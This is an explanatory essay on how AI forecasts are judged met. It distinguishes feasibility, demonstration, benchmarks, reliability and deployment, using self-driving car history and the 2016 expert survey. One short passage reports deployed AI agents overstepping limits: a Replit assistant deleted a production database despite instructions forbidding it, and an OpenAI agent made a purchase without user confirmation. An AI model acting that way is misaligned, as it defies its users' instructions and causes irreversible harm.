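# Laboratory demonstration or reliable deployment: when an AI milestone counts as reached

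## What has to happen before an AI forecast counts as met

"AI can drive a car" is a typical milestone in forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). A milestone is a stated achievement whose date people try to predict. Researchers and company founders have made such forecasts about driving, translation, programming and many other tasks. When the predicted date arrives, whether the forecast counts as met depends on how much evidence the person judging it requires. In 2012, for example, "AI can drive a car" was true only on some readings.

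On 1 May 2012 two officials from Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sat in the back of a Toyota Prius while Google's system drove it for much of a 22 km trip around Las Vegas. The car stopped for pedestrians, merged onto a freeway and backed off when a bicycle weaved in front of it, and the officials passed it. Popular Science's *Nevada Issues a Driver’s License to Google’s Self-Driving Car* (2012) described the result as a licence to drive "with no human intervention". The journalist Mark Harris later obtained the driving log under freedom-of-information law and reported in *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* that Google had picked the route and set limits on the road and weather conditions. One of its engineers, Chris Urmson, sat in the driver's seat, and Google's staff had to take control twice, once because construction work had blocked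 part of the road and the car had braked to a halt. *Google Gets First Driverless Car License* (Garthwaite, 2012) reported at the time that the licence was for a test vehicle.

A forecaster who wrote "AI will drive a car by 2012" could claim success by citing a witnessed drive or a pass in an official test. A sceptic could reply that a person took the wheel twice in 22 km, and that nobody could buy such a car.

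The two of them agree about the drive but disagree about the threshold, which is the kind and amount of evidence needed before a milestone counts as reached. Forecasters who want to avoid this disagreement write the threshold down in advance as resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast or bet comes out true or false. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks question writers to define their terms, think through edge cases and apply a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look ahead and say definitely whether the event happened. "AI will drive a car by 2012" fails because a clairvoyant who saw the Prius, the chosen route and Urmson's hands on the wheel still couldn't answer yes or no.

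### Five thresholds

Five thresholds cover most AI forecasts. Roughly from least to most demanding, they are feasibility, demonstration, passing a benchmark, reliability and deployment.

Unlike the other standards, feasibility doesn't require a working system. A 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), used this standard for 32 milestones. Under the survey's wording, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces, a task is feasible if a lab with the best resources could get it working within a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. The evidence is expert judgement about a project that may never begin, and nobody can confirm that judgement until somebody builds the system. Respondents to a later survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, instead forecast when milestones would be "achieved and made public",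 which is a stricter standard.

A demonstration is one success or a few, usually under conditions that the people showing the system have chosen. Popular Science mentioned a March 2012 video in which Steve Mahan, who is blind, took a Google car for a drive. Such a video is good evidence that the car could complete that drive, but it doesn't show how many other drives went wrong or what would happen on another street. Reporting a large total distance does not always help. Scientific American's *Google Is My Pilot* reported that Google's seven cars had covered more than 240,000 km by May 2011 with "minimal human intervention", but nobody can work out a failure rate without knowing the number of interventions.

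A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a set way of marking the answers. It produces a score that researchers can use to compare different systems, or results from different years. The Nevada DMV had something similar for Google's self-driving car. For each driving situation, examiners marked on a form whether the car had managed alone, needed some help or handed over completely. But the applicant could take tasks off the list. Google had warned that roundabouts were difficult, and Bruce Breslow, then head of the DMV, told colleagues that they could not fail a car for something its makers said it could not do yet. Even when the list is fixed, the score doesn't show how the system handles tasks that nobody thought to include, or how bad its mistakes are.

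To show that a system is reliable, testers have to repeat its tasks and disturb the conditions it works in. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on aviation, nuclear power and car-making to define four parts of reliability for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent is consistent if it gets the same result when it repeats a task, and robust if it keeps working when a tool times out or a user rephrases the request. It is predictable if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and safe, in their narrow sense, if its failures do limited harm. They leave safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% would still average well. Across 15 models, they found that two years of releases had improved reliability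 only slightly, and much less than accuracy. Even a good result on all four parts would not show whether anyone will pay for the system or whether the law will allow it.

Deployment is regular use by people outside the developer, for real purposes and with real consequences. Sales figures, user numbers and service records can show that a system is deployed, but not that it works well.

### Once, and whenever asked

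A single success proves that an AI system has done a task once, and later failures don't change that. The claim that it does the task whenever asked covers every request within some range, including requests nobody has made yet. If that claim is taken literally, one failure refutes it, and no finite number of successes can prove it. In practice, people soften it to a success rate, such as 99 requests in 100, and the rate they choose can considerably change the date when a milestone counts as reached.

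Philosophers face the same difficulty with human abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes someone who rolls a six with a fair die. That person was able to roll a six in what Alfred Mele calls the simple sense, because they did it. Intentional ability requires some control over the outcome, and philosophers dispute how much. Simon Kittle also distinguishes abilities by range. A tennis player who can serve only on a well-kept court with hardly any wind has a local ability, while one who can serve almost anywhere has a more global one. By analogy, the Prius's 22 km drive in traffic took far more than luck, but it demonstrated only a local ability, on the streets of Las Vegas in fine weather.

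An average score can fail to distinguish a model that solves tasks reliably from one that solves them only sometimes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example of two models that attempt ten tasks four times each. The steady model solves six tasks on every attempt and the other four on none. The erratic model solves nine tasks on some attempts, but no task on all four. If the erratic model succeeds three times out of four on six tasks and twice out of four on three more, it has 24 successes in 40 attempts, or 60%, the same as the steady model. But the erratic model leads by nine to six on tasks solved at least once and trails by six to zero on tasks solved every time.

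### When the order breaks

The five thresholds are ordered by how much they demand, but they can be met in a different order. Companies and governments deploy unreliable systems. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. In each case, people had judged the agent capable in internal assessments. These deployments met a forecast that AI would be "in use" for such work, but not a forecast that a business could depend on it.

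Legal obstacles can also delay deployment. In 2017 Audi presented a system that took over the driving in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, with the driver on standby. According to Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, the company had serious trouble bringing it to market because there was no clear legal framework for selling it. The example is imperfect, since a system that customers do not use builds up no public record of reliability. Still, a forecast of quick sales based on the state of the engineering would have been wrong because of the law.

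In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra raised the same possibility in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence for a much larger milestone, an AI population that could keep itself going if every human died. AI might become capable of this while people were still building and maintaining the power plants, in which case the capability would exist but the milestone would not have been reached.

### What a short forecast leaves out

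A forecast needs to specify more than a threshold. People who make a forecast in half a dozen words usually leave out the success rate, the operating conditions, the human assistance and the cost.

The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions. A car that crashes on one trip in 100 would pass most demonstrations but would be too dangerous to use as a taxi. The US aviation regulator aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a figure that Rabanser and colleagues cite as a model for thinking about AI.

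Operating conditions are the places, times, weather or kinds of task for which a system is meant to work. Car engineers call these the operational design domain. In an example from Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, the same lane-keeping system needs no driver on a well-lit highway, a driver on standby at night, and constant supervision in rain, fog or snow. For the Nevada test, Google ruled out snow, ice and dense fog, and its policy was for a person to take over at railway crossings without signals.

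Human assistance is help from people while the system works, whether they sit beside it, watch remotely or check its output. Urmson sitting in the driver's seat is the clearest example. Cost hardly came up in Nevada, although very few taxi firms would want a robot driver that cost a hundred times as much as a human one. Some forecasters address these points. The 2016 survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the stage when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" rules out human assistance, and "more cheaply" covers cost. The definition gives no success rate, unless "better" is meant to imply one.

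Someone also has to judge whether a forecast has been met. In Nevada the judges were officials, who accepted the applicant's own exclusions. Metaculus lets only its administrators resolve questions, not the people who wrote them, and normally rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle. The time limit probably favours thresholds that somebody can look up, such as a benchmark score, over reliability, which takes long testing to establish. In *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, Terraform and Goldhaber introduced a council of researchers with technical AI expertise so that forecasters could ask harder questions. Questions about feasibility most need such a panel, because there may be no event to look up.

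### NASA's technology readiness levels

Engineers have long used a graded scale to distinguish a laboratory demonstration from reliable deployment. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived seven technology readiness levels (TRLs) in 1974, and the agency adopted the current nine in the 1990s, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. At TRL 1, researchers have observed little more than the basic principles. TRL 4 means that the technology works in a laboratory, TRL 7 that a prototype works in the real operating environment, and TRL 9 that the finished system has worked successfully in operation. Each level applies to a particular design, so a proposed major improvement to a fuel cell at TRL 9 starts at TRL 1, while the existing cell stays at TRL 9.

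Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied the nine technology readiness levels (TRLs) to AI for the European Commission, and concluded that an AI technology has no definite level until someone specifies how general it has to be. A robot that vacuums floors is at TRL 9. A robot that also picked things up, put them back and cleaned every surface with people and pets around would be at a far lower level. They therefore plot readiness against generality. For cars, they measure generality by SAE International's six levels of driving automation. Their readiness ratings date from about 2021.

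| SAE level | Who drives | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | A person drives or supervises throughout | 9 |
| 3 | The system drives; a person must take over on request | 5–9, average 7 |
| 4 | The system drives within set operating conditions, with nobody on standby | 4–7, most often 5 |
| 5 | The system drives wherever a skilled driver could | Very low; no firm estimate |

The entry for SAE level 4 was debatable even then. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues meant to place each point according to the best performer in the field, and they described the driverless taxis that Waymo had been running in the suburbs of Phoenix since the end of 2020. Yet they wrote that no commercial level 4 system existed anywhere, because there was no legal framework, and rated level 4 at TRL 7 at most.

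TRLs only partly match the five thresholds. A benchmark result in the laboratory belongs around TRL 3 or 4, a demonstration on public roads at TRL 7 and deployment at TRL 9. No level corresponds to feasibility, because the levels describe work that people have already done, and none of the nine definitions specifies a success rate. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, say the scale also suits AI poorly. NASA devised it for hardware and software that behave the same way every time, whereas an AI system that works in the laboratory may get worse unpredictably in use. They report that Browne and colleagues, working on national security, found commercially mature systems at TRL 9 that dropped as low as level 1 on a scale that takes AI-specific risks into account.

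Researchers have tried to fix the scale. Lavin and Renard, in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020), give a system the level of its least mature part, so a car that has excellent cameras but handles construction sites poorly is rated on how it handles construction sites. Vasquez and colleagues give a launched system the top level only if its operators monitor it for declining performance. When a claim is broader than the tests behind it, they assign the level that the evidence supports for the broad claim, which is generally lower. Under that rule, "a Prius can drive itself on chosen streets in Las Vegas, in good weather, with an engineer ready to take over" might have reached level 7 in May 2012, while "AI can drive a car" would have been well below that level.

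## The 2016 expert survey and the meaning of "feasible"

The 2016 expert survey used feasibility as its threshold, the hardest one to check. In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and four co-authors wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Their paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reports that 352 of them (21%) responded.

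Each respondent considered four tasks drawn at random from a list of 32, which included beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, folding laundry and writing a New York Times best-seller. About half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The rest estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The samples were small. Thirty people answered about laundry, for example, so each version of that question had perhaps 15 answers. Combining the two versions, Grace's team found that respondents gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

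The survey counted a task as feasible if a top lab "could implement" it in under a year, whether or not the lab would choose to (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016).

This threshold requires no demonstration, so public evidence can confirm a feasibility forecast but can hardly ever refute it. If a company shows a robot folding laundry in public, the task was feasible by that day and probably some months earlier. If nobody shows one, the forecast may still be right, because the labs that could have built it may have preferred to build something else. Angry Birds is a likely example. The median respondent gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players within six years. It hadn't done so by 2023, but a leading lab had little to gain from trying.

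In their abstract, Grace's team wrote that researchers expected AI to outperform humans at translating languages "by 2024" and at writing high-school essays "by 2026", but they did not mention feasibility. They also described the milestones in a caption as matching human experts or professionals, although the translation question used an untrained bilingual for comparison and the laundry question an average shop employee. Someone who read only the abstract would have expected a machine that translated better than people by 2024, but the respondents had predicted only that by then a top lab could match an amateur within a year if it tried.

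### Levermore's scoring

Patrick Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) compared the forecasts with what had happened by early 2023. He replaced "feasible" with "publicly achieved" because he could not see what labs were able to do in private. About six and a half years had passed since the survey, but he checked only what respondents had forecast for the first five and a half, so that labs had a further year to build a system and do the task in public.

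Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. He added up the respondents' probabilities and estimated that they had expected about 9. He thought his count was probably too low as an answer to the original question, because a task can be feasible before anyone has done it.

The forecasts were more accurate about how many tasks AI would meet than about which ones. The median respondent had given eight of the tasks at least a 50% chance by the five-and-a-half-year mark. Levermore ultimately judged that AI had met ten tasks, four of those eight and six of the 24 that respondents thought less likely. Levermore thought AI had moved faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

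Levermore (2023) graded the individual forecasts with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19. Two days later he raised this to 0.21, after changing his mind about two milestones: beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II, and explaining a machine's moves in a computer game to a layman.

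Under this formula, the effect of a single verdict depends on the forecast's probability. A forecast with probability *p* adds (1 − *p*)² to the total if the event happened and *p*² if it did not. The difference is 1 − 2*p*, so with 32 forecasts, reversing one verdict shifts the average by |1 − 2*p*|/32. The shift is zero for a forecast of 50% and 0.8/32, or 0.025, for a forecast of 10%.

In Levermore's revision, changing the StarCraft verdict from met to not met had no effect on the average, because he had entered that forecast as 50%. He had entered the forecast about an AI explaining its moves in a game as 10%, and changing that verdict from not met to met accounted for the average's entire rise from 0.1875 to 0.2125.

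### Judging feasibility itself

In 2020 the AI company DeepMind announced that its system Agent57 had beaten a human baseline at all 57 Atari games in a standard benchmark. The survey's milestone was to outperform professional game testers on "all Atari games" without game-specific knowledge. Hundreds of Atari games exist, so Agent57 had not literally met the milestone. Grace asked the harder question of whether a top lab could now do so within a year.

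She first checked the human scores used for comparison and found that they came from professional testers for at least 49 of the games. As far as she could tell, the system used no game-specific knowledge. Researchers had chosen about 50 of the games more or less at random, so success on those suggested that similar methods would handle the rest without much extra work. She concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible, although the median respondent had given it only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2021.

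Grace's argument depends on the sample of games. She acknowledged that researchers had been developing methods on these particular games for about eight years, so the methods might work better on them than on other games. She thought the effect was unlikely to be large enough to matter. Levermore later marked the same milestone as not met, which was reasonable for the threshold he had chosen.

In another scoring from 2023, *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander counted 11 milestones as reached, including the high-school essay, which Levermore had marked as not met. Alexander concluded that the experts had judged the pace of progress about right. One of his tables dates speech transcription to 2022 and generating a video from a new angle to 2021, but a later table in the same article marks both as not reached.

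These disagreements are large enough to change how the experts are judged. If Levermore had accepted Grace's view of Atari and Alexander's view of the essay, both of which he had entered at 10%, the experts' score would have risen from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% throughout. If he had also followed Alexander's later table on transcription and video, the score would have fallen back to 0.21.

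### The ten-year dates fall due

The survey's ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. No full rescoring of the 32 tasks seems to have appeared since 2023, but the forecasts for five of them, listed below, are enough to show how the verdicts depend on the threshold.

| Task | Years to an even chance | Chance within ten years | Years to an even chance, both groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 5.5 | 55% | 5.6 |
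| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | 10 | 50% | 8.2 |
| Translate about as well as a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", for "most types of text" and "most popular languages" | 7 | 50% | 8 |
| Provide phone banking "as well as human operators can", and "without annoying customers more than humans" | 6 | 40% | 8.2 |
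| Match a typical person at transcribing speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" | 10 | 65% | 7.8 |

The first two columns of numbers come from different respondents and are sometimes inconsistent. For laundry, people who gave dates thought there was a 90% chance within ten years, while people who gave probabilities said 55%. What "the experts predicted" for 2026 therefore depends partly on which group one picks.

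Clothes-folding robots have a history of failed products. A Japanese company introduced a $16,000 folding machine called Laundroid but filed for bankruptcy in 2019, according to the Chinese news report *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). As late as March 2026, the Italian news article *Una cosa che i robot proprio non sanno fare* (Il Post, 2026) still presented folding as something robots can't do.

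That July the American company Sunday Robotics announced that its wheeled robot, Memo, folded clothes with a success rate above 99% in unfamiliar homes. The tests included inside-out trousers, 8XL shirts, baby clothes and a blacked-out room, but humanoid.guide points out that Sunday ran the tests and reported the results itself. Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, criticized the rest of the industry in IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026), saying that viewers of demonstration videos usually can't tell how many attempts the robot needed or what the conditions were. He proposed that companies state the task, the setting, and any extra training or human help.

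In December, Sunday published results from 20 homes, whose owners it had picked from the waiting list for a test programme. 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that over several weeks Memo did 121 folding jobs and handled 1,860 items with no hardware failures, and that it worked without remote control for 99.8% of its working time. This is much better evidence than a video. But a badly folded shirt lowers the 99.8% only if somebody takes over, so the figure is not a success rate. It also doesn't show whether Memo is as fast as a shop employee.

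Another trial did measure speed. A robot from the French start-up Gobano Robotics spent an 18-hour shift folding white towels in an industrial laundry. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that it succeeded 99.5% of the time but managed only 68% of a human worker's output. By that measure it fails the milestone, which requires folding "as fast" as a person, and towels are easier to fold than the mixed stock of a clothing store. But two of these robots together would outpace the worker, and the question doesn't rule out using two.

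A task was feasible in mid-2026 if a top lab could have finished it by mid-2027. To match a human on towels, Gobano's robot would have to become about 47% faster, and someone would then have to get the same result with clothes. Given how much changed between March and December, that seems more likely than not. A sceptic could disagree, and no trial so far would prove either view wrong.

**Python code.** Both 2023 scorings counted this task as met, and Alexander dated it to 2021. The only real objection is that the system was supposed to be given only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work, whereas a language model has usually seen quicksort many times in training. Levermore and Alexander accepted the task as met anyway. By 2026 forecasters had moved on to far longer programming tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) found that a January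 forecast of AI's time horizon on software, the length of task it completes half the time, already looked too low by early March.

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, came close to professional transcribers on English speech. The survey required only the level of a typical person, but it specified noise and a variety of accents, which probably explains why Alexander could mark the transcription task both ways. Automatic transcription is now deployed as an ordinary feature of phones and meeting software, but somebody would have to test it in noisy rooms with many accents to show that it is reliable under the survey's conditions.

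Deployment alone doesn't show that a system has reached a milestone defined by comparison with people. When the survey began in 2016, millions of people were already using machine translation, and banks already had automated phone lines. Yet the respondents thought it would be years before AI matched an untrained bilingual person at translation or a human operator at phone banking, and they were surely right.

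Translating as well as an untrained bilingual is a modest standard, and by 2026 general-purpose language models meet it for most everyday text in the major languages. Their performance is less certain for less common languages and text types, and translation has a long history of premature claims. It is also less clear whether AI has reached the phone banking milestone. An AI system can explain a bank's website or order a replacement card, so a demonstration is easy to arrange. To show that the system annoys customers no more than a person would, a bank would have to send similar calls to the system and to human operators, then compare complaints and unsolved problems. It would also have to let the system make changes to accounts.

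On this evidence, a reasonable set of verdicts for December 2026 would be:

| Task | Feasible | Demonstration | Benchmark | Reliability | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Transcription | Met | Met | Met in English | Open for noise and accents | Met |
| Translation | Met | Met | Met for major languages | Open for some languages and texts | Met |
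| Phone banking | Probably met | Met for routine requests | No agreed test | Open | Partly met |
| Laundry | Probably met | Not met at human speed | No agreed test | Promising, from companies' own trials | Small trials and early sales |

All five tasks are met or probably met if the standard is feasibility, so the experts' forecasts of even odds by 2026 look slightly cautious. If the standard is reliability, only the Python task is clearly met, and the same forecasts look optimistic. The translation and phone-banking rows are the easiest to dispute.

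The survey's biggest error may turn out to be in mathematics. One of the 32 tasks was to come up with theorems and prove them "routinely and autonomously", at a standard that top journals would publish. The combined forecast gave this an even chance after 43 years, or around 2059. In January 2026 the Planned Obsolescence author predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, after AI had proved dozens of theorems, the author decided that this forecast was wrong, but on a closer look found the result "more ambiguous". Whether AI has reached the 2016 milestone is also open to argument, because the task requires new theorems and the words "routinely" and "autonomously" can be read in different ways, but that argument has begun 33 years before the forecast date.

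### The survey's later rounds

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with almost identical questions (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*) and ran it again in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports 738 respondents for 2022 and 2,778 for 2023. The researchers kept the definition of "feasible" and all 32 tasks, including any they thought AI had already achieved.

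That decision produced some strange answers. The 2022 respondents gave AI an even chance of writing simple Python code by 2025, though Alexander counts that as done in 2021. They said 2027 for playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although an AI called Pluribus had beaten a former champion in 2019. The definition of "feasible" doesn't explain these answers, since whatever a lab has already done is feasible. Some respondents may have had a stricter milestone in mind, because Pluribus had never won the tournament itself. Alexander suspects that many gave whatever number of years sounded right for a problem of that difficulty. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates moved back by a median of three years.

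If Alexander is right, the good score for 2016 was partly luck. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the 2022 survey closed, and the judges Alexander cites ruled that it met five more of the milestones. The respondents had expected those five to take four to ten years.

### Human-level AI and the automation of all jobs

Respondents also forecast one of two broader milestones: "high-level machine intelligence", which covers every task, or "full automation of labor", when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined 2016 forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first within 45 years and the second within 122 years. In 2023, the 50% dates were 2047 and 2116, respectively.

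AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the same instruction for both questions: "Think feasibility, not adoption." Full automation requires only that machines "could be built" to do each job. Both questions therefore use the same threshold, so the gap between their answers is not a delay between demonstration and deployment.

If anything, full automation should come before high-level machine intelligence. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. Yet respondents in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and full automation a 0.01% chance.

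Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but suggest it may be a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently depending on its wording. The two versions also differed in other ways. Only people forecasting machine intelligence had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People forecasting full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. Whatever the cause, neither date is a forecast of when employers will replace their workers.

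## Self-driving cars: from single drives to a safety record

Engineers have been showing self-driving cars to the public for more than thirty years, and since 2020 one company has run a driverless taxi service and published its crash record. Forecasts about driving can therefore be judged against a long public history, which the survey's laundry forecasts lacked.

### The demonstration drives

On 23 July 1995 Dean Pomerleau, a research scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Todd Jochem, a doctoral student there, set off from Pittsburgh for San Diego in a modified Pontiac minivan. They called the trip "No Hands Across America". A program called RALPH steered, using video images to work out where the road went. Automotive IQ's *Top Five* gives RALPH's share of the steering as 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98%. The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to Carnegie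 Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*.

The 98% is a share of the distance, not a success rate. The other 52 miles could have been one long stretch through a city or hundreds of brief interventions by the human driver, and these would have very different implications for a car with nobody in it. RALPH also did not decide when to slow down or stop, and many of the hard decisions in driving are of that kind.

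The vehicles in the 2005 Grand Challenge drove with nobody on board, but on a course with no pedestrians, traffic lights or oncoming cars. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had held a first race across the Mojave Desert in March 2004, and no vehicle got further than about seven and a half miles. In October 2005, five of the 23 finalists completed a 132-mile course. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of GPS points and speed limits, so the vehicles had to stay on the track and avoid obstacles but did not have to choose a route. Officials could halt any vehicle by radio. Stanley's win was a single success, and 18 other finalists failed to complete the same course.

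Ten years later, in October 2015, a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals drove Steve Mahan, the blind man from the company's 2012 video, through ordinary traffic in Austin, Texas. He was alone in the car, and no police car followed. But the ride was short, the prototype's top speed was 25 mph, and Google had chosen and mapped the area. The company did not announce the ride until December 2016, so it could have kept quiet if the ride had gone badly.

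Carnegie Mellon University quotes Pomerleau recalling that in 1995 his team predicted that "fully autonomous driving" was 10 to 20 years away, and adding that "our prediction wasn't that far off". If one demonstration is enough, the prediction missed its upper limit by three months, because Mahan's ride came 20 years and three months after the minivan left Pittsburgh. If the threshold is a service open to the public, it took 25 years. If "fully" means that a car can drive anywhere a person could, the milestone has not been reached. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, states in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that no such vehicle exists yet.

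### Levy and Murnane on driving in traffic

In 2004, the year of the failed desert race, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which work computers could take over. They put arithmetic at the easy end, because people can write down its rules, and driving in traffic at the hard end. A truck driver responds to a constant stream of sights, sounds and vibrations, and Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules behind even a left turn across oncoming traffic.

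In October 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads in California. In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), Brynjolfsson and McAfee compared the announcement with Levy and Murnane's book to show how far recent technology had "taken us by surprise". They later wrote in *The Second Machine Age* that Google's system had started to overturn Levy and Murnane's conclusion in just a few years.

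The verdict was premature, because Google's cars of 2010 had shown only that a computer could do much of the driving while people supervised. A trained driver sat at the wheel and a second employee watched the software. The cars had not shown that the driver could be removed, which is what matters in a book about jobs. In May 2019 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that every experimental deployment on public roads anywhere in the world still had a safety person in the vehicle. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, was then limiting its trial in Phoenix to 400 approved people. Chris Urmson, who had sat in the driver's seat for the Nevada test, had once hoped that his son would not need a licence by 2020. By 2019, in a remark Brooks quotes, he expected driverless cars to spread "over the next 30 to 50 years".

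According to IIHS, Waymo's driverless service for the public began in Phoenix in 2020, ten years after Google's announcement and 16 after the book. By then Levy and Murnane were clearly wrong if they meant that computers would never drive in traffic. The reason they gave was sounder, because nobody did write down the rules of a left turn. Engineers instead built machines that infer such rules from human examples, as the economist David Autor explained in 2014. Most of the truck drivers in Levy and Murnane's example still have human successors, so readers who took the book as career advice in 2004 were not badly misled.

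### Musk's coast-to-coast drive

On 19 October 2016 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told reporters that one of the company's cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Musk called this a "demonstration drive", and a single trip on a day of Tesla's choosing would have fulfilled the forecast. The forecast was unusually clear about human assistance. The Verge's *Tesla wants new self-driving tech to autonomously road trip* (2016) reported that the car would go from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square, drop off its passenger and park itself, all "without the need for a single touch", even to recharge. Musk also said that every car Tesla was then building already had "level 5" capability, as Fehrenbacher (2016) reported in Fortune.

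Tesla did not make the drive in 2017 or 2018. When it announced its 2017 results, it confirmed that it had not made the drive and said it would do so in 2018, according to The Drive.

A Tesla owner eventually came close to making the promised drive. Around the turn of 2026, David Moss went from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in a Model 3 using the software Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). He reported that he never took over from the software during the 2,732-mile trip. CleanTechnica's *A Tesla Completes Coast-to-Coast Journey Driving Itself the Whole Way* (2026) compared the trip with the 2016 promise, which had named New York as the destination, and concluded that it had finally happened, "Sort of."

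A few weeks later Alex Roy and two companions completed the promised route. Hurd (2026), in *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York*, reports that their 2024 Model S covered 3,081 miles from Redondo Beach to New York in 58 hours and 22 minutes, including just over ten hours of charging. It drove through snow squalls near the end. The software disengaged once, when Roy touched the wheel by accident. The team left a member at a rest stop in Pennsylvania and let the car make a 90-minute detour to fetch him rather than take control and turn around. Roy filmed the whole drive.

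Musk's promise failed on any reading as a forecast about 2017, but the milestone itself, with no date attached, was mostly reached in January 2026, eight years late. The accidental touch is a minor shortfall compared with the fact that Musk promised "full autonomy" and Roy's team used a system that legally and practically needs an attentive driver. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026), published that July, includes the footnote "The vehicle is not autonomous." The trip also didn't include the empty car going off to park itself in Manhattan. Roy's car was eight years newer than the ones Musk had described as ready for level 5, so the drive doesn't support that claim.

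Roy's team had tried the route with each new version of the software, and this was the first run without an intervention. It was therefore the best of several attempts, which is enough for a demonstration.

### How many miles prove reliability

Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) presents Moss's journey, part of a run of more than 12,000 miles, as a demonstration of the software's "reliability". The length of a clean run limits how much it can prove about reliability.

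Suppose a car has a constant chance *r* of failing in each mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. If *r* is 3/*n*, that chance is e⁻³, or about 5%, and it is even lower for higher failure rates. So after *n* miles without a failure, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

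For 12,000 miles without an intervention, the rule gives an upper limit of one intervention per 4,000 miles. Even that is generous to Tesla, because the rule applies only if someone chose the test before seeing the result. Among thousands of owners, a few will have long runs without an intervention by luck, and those are the runs people hear about. American drivers have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles.

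In 2016 *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to deaths, which are far rarer. It started from the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013, a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

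One death along the way would not show that the cars were dangerous, but it would raise the distance needed for the proof to about 435 million miles, because with one failure the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that the rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers. For the second question, they wanted an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it was real.

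| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
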